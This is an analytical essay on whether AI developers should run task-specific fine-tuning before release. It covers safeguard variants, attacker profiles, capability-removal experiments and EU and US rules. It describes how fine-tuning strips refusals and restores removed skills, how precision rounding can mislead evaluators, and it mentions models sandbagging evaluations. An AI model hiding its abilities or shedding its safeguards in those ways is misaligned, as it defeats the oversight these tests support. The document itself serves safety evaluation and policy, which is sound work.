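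The number of companies reporting versions without refusals rose from two to four in about a year, but still none reported task-specific fine-tuning of its flagship model. The gpt-oss study doesn't count because gpt-oss was not OpenAI's flagship. The reviewers probably didn't overlook fine-tuning, since the 2026 index lists it among the techniques a good elicitation strategy can include.

Task-specific fine-tuning takes more work, which probably explains much of the difference. Developers can use one helpful-only model for tests in many areas, but fine-tuning needs new data and new training for each.

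Companies may be doing more than they publish. In its August post, OpenAI said it was applying its strictest security to work involving "Astra or cyber models", which suggests that it has models specialised for cybersecurity. If it has compared these with their general-purpose counterparts, it may already know roughly how much specialised training adds, though the post gives no scores for them. This is thin evidence, since OpenAI may have meant models built for defenders or models that are simply good at cybersecurity. But it is a reason not to assume that every gap in the table means the developer ran no test.

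An independent check of a company's internal tests could settle such questions. The Future of Life Institute looked for developers that had hired outside experts to verify their dangerous capability evaluations and judge their quality, but found no mention of this for any of the nine companies' flagship models. METR's review of the gpt-oss study shows that such checks are possible.

### Scores before and after safeguards

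A company that does all its testing in private could still publish two results for each model, one with safeguards and one without. FAR.AI researchers argued for this in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that companies rarely tested both versions, used methods that were hard to compare, and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy. They wanted companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies and to meet minimum standards for public disclosure.

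Regulators need test results both with and without safeguards. Suppose two models each help with 2% of harmful requests when their safeguards are on. Without safeguards, one scores 20% on a test of dangerous skills and the other 80%. The first would still be fairly harmless if someone broke its safeguards, while the second's safety depends entirely on them. A regulator who saw only the 2% would treat the two models alike, and one who saw only the 80% might ban a model that its developer had protected well.

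Meta came close to this with Muse Spark. It classed the model's chemical and biological risk as high without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Readers can see that the case for release depends on the safeguards, though such broad categories are less informative than scores.

A reporting standard called STREAM, first published in 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, addresses this vagueness. Developers who follow it state which version of a model they tested, which safeguards were active, and how they elicited its capabilities. Such reports would make the table above much easier to fill in. But STREAM only covers reporting, so a company could follow it fully without doing any fine-tuning, as long as it said so. That would still be progress, because readers would no longer have to guess whether a company had done fine-tuning that its report didn't mention.

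The most detailed recent example is an outside evaluator's report, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which describes tests of the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the outer biological filters in one version. Another, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither the filters nor the model's own biological safeguards. Others had the full protections of the public product.

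On a virology troubleshooting test, the versions of the model released to SecureBio scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from these scores. The versions' similar scores suggest that the safeguards changed how often the model refused much more than its ability to answer correctly.

The versions differed far more on a test of whether an agent could get around the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The railfree version scored 69.8%. The first version without outer filters refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused them all. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. All the versions with full protections also refused every request.

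This is a good reason to test several versions. If SecureBio had received only the fully protected model, it would have missed the weakness in the model's own refusals, because the outer filters were blocking the requests anyway. The updated version without filters refused 100% of requests, so SecureBio needed the railfree version to measure the ability behind those refusals. SecureBio's summary doesn't list a version with extra training in biology, so the scores don't show how capable a determined specialist could make the model.

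OpenAI's own figures are harder to combine in this way. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at the highest reasoning setting and safety at the lowest settings available to users. Each choice makes sense by itself, because testing at the highest setting is meant to show the most the model can do, and the lowest settings cover how most people use it. But any difference between the two results reflects the reasoning setting as well as the safeguards. To show what the safeguards do, OpenAI would have to publish at least one pair of results at the same setting.

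## Should pre-release testing include fine-tuning comparable to what outsiders can do?

The case for fine-tuning a model for dangerous tasks before releasing it depends mostly on who else could do the training. It is strong if the developer is about to publish the model's weights and weak if nobody outside the company can train the model.

### The case for a duty

Anyone who wants to misuse a model and can fine-tune it has good reason to fine-tune it. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that fine-tuning easily removes current safeguards from a model with open or stolen weights. The same person can then train the model on the harmful task itself, so developers who leave this step out of their tests assume a weaker attacker than the real one.

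A developer that skips this test has to guess how much fine-tuning would add to the model's capabilities, and past results are a poor guide because they vary so much. Fine-tuning the model and testing it replaces the guess with a measurement. Machine-learning researchers often do this, fine-tuning a general model on similar tasks to find out how good it can get at one of them.

Developers also can't undo a mistaken release of open weights. Shah and colleagues warn that someone may discover a new technique after a release that shows the model went out without sufficient safeguards. The developer of a closed model can then add a filter or restrict access, but nobody can do this for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Developers of open models therefore have more reason to look for such techniques before release.

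### The case against a general duty

Fine-tuning tests take time and money for each area of risk. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. At that pace, a two-month test would either delay every release or finish when the company was about to replace the model.

The test also creates a hazard, because the company has to build and store a model that is as good as possible at helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An employee could misuse the model, or someone could steal it. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that containment can fail. If nobody outside the company can fine-tune a model, the developer may be creating the only dangerous version of it.

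The gains may be small, too. Task-specific training added little to gpt-oss's scores, though that is only one model from 2025.

Finally, it is not obvious how much effort developers should put into fine-tuning. Shah and colleagues write that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. A developer could be safe by putting in more effort than any likely attacker, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They call the right amount "an open question". A rule that simply required fine-tuning would allow too little effort, because a developer could comply with a short, half-hearted training run.

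Training the model at several budgets would give the developer a better reason to stop. Suppose a model scores 42% after $10,000 of training, 45% after $100,000 and 48% after $1 million, and the capability threshold is 60%. The scores fit a simple formula:

score = a + b × log₁₀(budget)

Here b, the number of points that each tenfold increase in spending adds, is 3, so the model would reach 60% only after $10 billion of training, and the developer can reasonably stop. If the scores were 42%, 48% and 54%, b would be 6 and the model would reach the threshold at $10 million, which some companies but few criminals could spend. Real results may not follow a neat line, and data can matter more than money. But the two cheaper runs add only 11% to the cost of the largest one, and they show whether the score is still climbing.

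### Describing the attacker

Making the duty depend on outsiders' access would avoid much of the cost and hazard, but developers would have to say which outsiders they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's 2026 master's project at Tsinghua University, compares how twelve developers describe attackers in their safety frameworks. Some use labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them, and others describe no attacker at all. The start-up Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such descriptions.

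Zhang proposes describing attackers on six scales: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Only attackers in the top two of the five AI skill tiers can change a model's weights themselves. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time scale from less than a day to more than six months. If developers used these scales, readers could see whether two tests of a "well-resourced" attacker assumed similar budgets or ones that differed by a factor of a hundred.

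An attacker's skill and money matter for fine-tuning only if the attacker also has a way to train the model. There are four main situations.

| Route | Who could train the model | Likely training budget | What the developer can still do | Matching test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with the skill and computing power | From under $50 to millions of dollars | Nothing about copies already downloaded | Anti-refusal training, then task-specific fine-tuning in each dangerous area |
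| Fine-tuning API | Customers of the service | Whatever the service allows | Screen the data, monitor use, delete tuned models, close the service | Training through the same service and under the same limits |
| Ordinary access only | Nobody outside the company | None | Monitor use, close accounts, add filters, withdraw the model | A helpful-only version with good tools and many attempts |
| Stolen weights | The thieves, and anyone they share the weights with | Often millions of dollars, and far more for a state | Very little | The open-weights test, with the budget of a thief the company's security can't stop |

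### Open weights and the biology start-up

A developer releasing open weights should test near the top of the range of budgets that outsiders might have for fine-tuning, because it can't withdraw the weights if its estimate turns out too low. OpenAI did roughly this for gpt-oss when it assumed a seven-figure budget.

That assumption left out METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains a model and publishes the new weights. The start-up means no harm, but it may have money, experienced biologists and unpublished laboratory results that no terrorist group could collect. A malicious user would then at most have to remove the improved model's refusals. Zhang's scales don't easily capture this, because they describe one person or group at a time, while in this case the skill and the bad intentions belong to different people.

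Shah and colleagues' objection to exceeding the attacker's effort is weaker here because the start-up would put in the extra effort for commercial reasons, whether or not any attacker could match it. The developer could therefore ask what its best-funded lawful users are likely to do with the model, and include at least one training run of that kind in its testing.

Alternatively, the start-up could have to test its own version before publishing it. Under European Union guidelines, a company that modifies a model may become responsible for it as a new model if the change is significant. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission generally presumes a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.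 For the larger gpt-oss model, a third would be about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. For a model that cost $90 million to train, it would be $30 million.

The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level, so the start-up may not count as having made a new model. Its work could easily go untested, since the original developer didn't test for it either. A threshold based on computing power also suits this case poorly, because a small amount of training on rare laboratory data could matter more than a great deal of training on ordinary text. It would make more sense to require testing from anyone who publishes a version trained heavily on biology or hacking, however much computing they used. A start-up with investors and a reputation would probably follow such a rule, though criminals would ignore it.

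### A fine-tuning API

The provider of a fine-tuning API controls almost everything about how customers train the model. It can inspect their data, limit how much of the model they change, and keep its filters running on the tuned model. If something goes wrong, it can delete the tuned model or close the service.

To match what a customer could do, evaluators should fine-tune the model through the same service. They need to know how often harmful data gets past the provider's checks, and how capable the model becomes when it does. They should also try harmless data, because training on it can accidentally weaken the model's refusals. If the service offers reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example answers, the test should include it.

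Monitoring makes a large difference to the first of these questions. Suppose the checks catch 99% of harmful training files. Someone who submits 100 files has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if each has an independent 1% chance. If the provider closes the account after the fifth attempt, the chance falls to about 5%. (A determined attacker would open more accounts, so the provider also has to verify its customers.)

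This test is cheaper and safer than OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, because the tuned model never has to leave the provider's servers or run without filters. A developer that adds fine-tuning six months after a model's release can wait until then to test the service.

### Ordinary access only

Outsiders who can only send prompts can't train the model, however much money they have. They can look for ways around its refusals, give it better tools, and retry many times. Testers can cover most of this by giving a helpful-only version strong agent software and plenty of attempts. Task-specific fine-tuning would measure a danger that these users couldn't create.

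Developers still have reason to fine-tune models occasionally in pre-release tests, for example to expose suspected sandbagging, as in the auditing game. It may also be worth doing when a model scores just below a threshold, because a better prompt or tool could have the same effect as a little training. A company that plans to sell a specialised version for security work or drug discovery should test that version, since it will be doing the fine-tuning itself.

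### Stolen weights

A thief with a copy of the weights can do everything that the user of an open model can, so the difference is in who can get the weights. Zhang summarises the think tank RAND's division of potential thieves into five levels. The second level is a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000, the third includes criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth is the most capable cyber institutions carrying out their highest-priority operations.

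In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind argued that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological and similar weapons have low to medium resources, and are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at RAND's third security level. That is plausible, but a more capable thief could sell or publish the weights, making them available to people who couldn't have stolen them. The argument also doesn't apply to cyberattacks, where the same framework mentions well-resourced states.

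The test should therefore assume that the model is stolen by whichever thieves the company's security can't stop. If the company can keep out criminals but perhaps not a major state, the test would have to match the state's budget, which no developer is likely to do. A state with its own advanced models may also gain little from the theft, and the test would create a fine-tuned version that could itself be stolen. It seems more sensible to assume that a capable thief could push the model over the threshold, and to spend the money on security instead of the test.

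### Removing the dangerous ability instead

If developers could delete a dangerous ability from a model's weights, attackers would have much less to exploit, and a fine-tuning test might be unnecessary. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested existing methods for doing this in finished models. None of them met all three criteria for success: removing the ability, withstanding attempts to restore it, and leaving neighbouring skills intact.

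Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as facts about geography and films and the ability to program in Perl. In one experiment, they trained two versions of a model called Qwen3-8B to refuse 159 geography questions, and both refused every one. The researchers then took possible answers from a weaker model and asked the defended models whether each one was correct. When the right answer was on the list, the defended models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. (An attacker would have gained little in this case, because over all 159 facts the weaker model's own majority answers were right slightly more often.)

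Removing a skill was harder than blocking facts. When Proud and Fram edited every layer of the model to remove its ability to program in Perl, that ability barely changed for a long time and then collapsed. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. This made it hard to stop at the right moment, and many runs damaged the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough of its Perl ability.

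Editing a single layer was much cleaner, and all five runs reached the target without exceeding the limits on damage to other skills. But training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in every run. This quick recovery suggests that the edit had mostly hidden the skill, much as a password lock does.

Defences against one attack didn't necessarily work against another. Proud and Fram trained some models to keep refusing even if someone edited the weights to remove refusals. These models still refused at least 88.8% of the time after such an attack, while ordinary refusal training failed completely. But eight steps of fine-tuning, the fewest the researchers tried, overcame both types of training.

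The researchers also found that numerical precision can mislead evaluators. Developers often train models at high precision and release them at lower precision, and the rounding can erase small changes. After the weakest of the eight-example attacks, 82% of the recovered Perl ability disappeared when the researchers tested the model at 16-bit precision. An evaluator might conclude that the ability could not be recovered, but after slightly stronger training, almost all of the recovered ability remained at 16-bit precision.

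The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and none of the abilities were dangerous, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. The experiments also didn't test filtering hazardous material out of the training data, though UK AISI warned that filtering might not withstand fine-tuning either. Proud and Fram conclude that removal after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Even a better method would need a fine-tuning test, because the developer would have to show how much work it takes to restore the ability.

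### What the European Union requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the nearest thing to a legal duty. It describes how developers of the most powerful models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that developers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since August 2, 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

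An appendix on elicitation requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. Its examples include fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario".

The appendix gives fine-tuning only as an example, so a signatory doesn't have to do it for every model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reads the appendix the same way. But the minimum requirement depends on the attacker's access to the model. If a developer's risk scenario includes someone who can fine-tune the model, it is hard to see how the developer could match that person's abilities without fine-tuning. Any credible scenario for an open-weight model would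 include such a person.

The weakness is that developers write the scenarios themselves. A developer that assumes an unskilled attacker with $500 has much less fine-tuning to match in its tests. The minimum may not cover the biology start-up, because the start-up isn't misusing the model.

Other parts of the Code support the same approach. Signatories must check whether their safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and must take account of how they plan to release the model. They must specify which thieves their security is meant to stop, which also indicates who might still get the weights. In their reports to the Commission's AI Office, they must explain how they elicited the model's abilities and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model. They must also leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.

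Under the Code, signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access to a model before release, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code doesn't mention letting these evaluators fine-tune the model, although they are supposed to follow the same appendix on elicitation. Signatories can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, they must give some independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe.

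CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond what companies were doing at the time. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral had expressed support for the Code, while Meta had refused to sign. According to CSET, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the law, but the Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

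The European Commission can also test models itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can require access to a model's weights and to the system's internal state while the model runs. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but experts with the weights could fine-tune the model.

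### What industry objected to

Companies have mainly opposed giving outsiders so much access. In March 2025, Euronews (2025) quoted the technology lobby group CCIA complaining of "burdensome external risk assessments" in a draft of the Code. Microsoft made the argument in more detail. Its German subsidiary sent papers on two of the drafts to Germany's economics ministry (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025).

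In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, which it said went far beyond the usual practice of giving selected assessors access under strict rules. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that outside assessment should be optional because the AI Act allows internal testing, qualified assessors are scarce, and there is no agreed way to judge their work. The final Code keeps outside assessment but provides for only "adequate" access.

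CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) raised similar concerns about the Commission's own powers. It called the proposed access to weights and source code disproportionate, and said evaluators should use an API wherever possible and get deeper access only as a last resort. It also opposed letting the Commission switch off the logs that record what evaluators do, since companies use them for security. The final regulation gives companies 21 days to respond to findings instead of 14, and lets them raise concerns about an expert's independence. But the Commission kept its power to request weights and to have logging disabled where necessary.

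Weights are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the worry about access is reasonable. But it is a much weaker objection to fine-tuning by the developer's own staff, who already have the weights. None of the three papers mentions fine-tuning, though Microsoft's own safety framework lists it as one way to elicit a capability and ties the amount of effort to the resources attackers could have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that passage at 75%, noting that it could give more detail on attackers' resources and how much computing power to use for fine-tuning.

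### American state laws

American states have asked for less. Zhang observes that governments have mostly required transparency about weapons and cyberattack risks and have not prescribed technical methods, citing California's SB 53 as an example.

Under SB 53, the computing power that a developer uses for fine-tuning counts towards the threshold at which the law covers a model, and large developers must publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version. Both provisions concern the developer's own changes, so a developer can comply without testing what outsiders could do by fine-tuning the model.

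New York came closer to requiring such a test. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increases the risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that made it more like California's law, so the June wording is not a reliable indication of what developers will have to do.

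### Where the sides really differ

A fine-tuning test is worth running if

q × L > c + d + h

where q is the chance that the result changes the developer's decision for the better, L is the harm this would prevent, c is the cost of the test, d is the cost of the delay, and h is the expected harm from creating a dangerous version. If the cost and delay come to $3 million and q is 1%, the test is worthwhile when it could prevent more than $300 million of harm, leaving h aside.

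Much of the disagreement is about q, which depends on how much fine-tuning adds and how close the model already is to a threshold. Newer models may gain more than gpt-oss did. Developers could help settle this by fine-tuning two or three current models at several budgets and publishing the scores. If even the largest budget added only 2 or 3 points, a helpful-only test with a modest margin would usually be enough. If it added 15 or 20 points, releasing weights without a fine-tuning test would be very hard to justify.

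It would also be useful to know whether developers can reliably estimate the gain from fine-tuning by using a smaller model from the same family or a harmless version of the task. If so, they could run the full test only on models that might cross a threshold.

People also disagree about h, the danger of building a dangerous model in order to test it. This concern is weakest for open-weight models. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone with the right skills can build a similar version, so the developer's own copy adds little danger. If the developer decides not to publish because of the test results, it can delete the copy. For a closed model, the fine-tuned version may be more dangerous than anything an outsider could get, and the test would be easier to defend if the developer had a good record of keeping such versions secure.

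Measurements alone can't settle how far a developer is responsible for what lawful users like the biology start-up do, but they would help. Many people publish retrained versions of open models, and evaluators could run dangerous capability tests on the ones most heavily retrained in biology and cybersecurity. If these regularly score higher than the developer's own fine-tuned version, then assuming a lone attacker with a few million dollars underestimates what outsiders can do.
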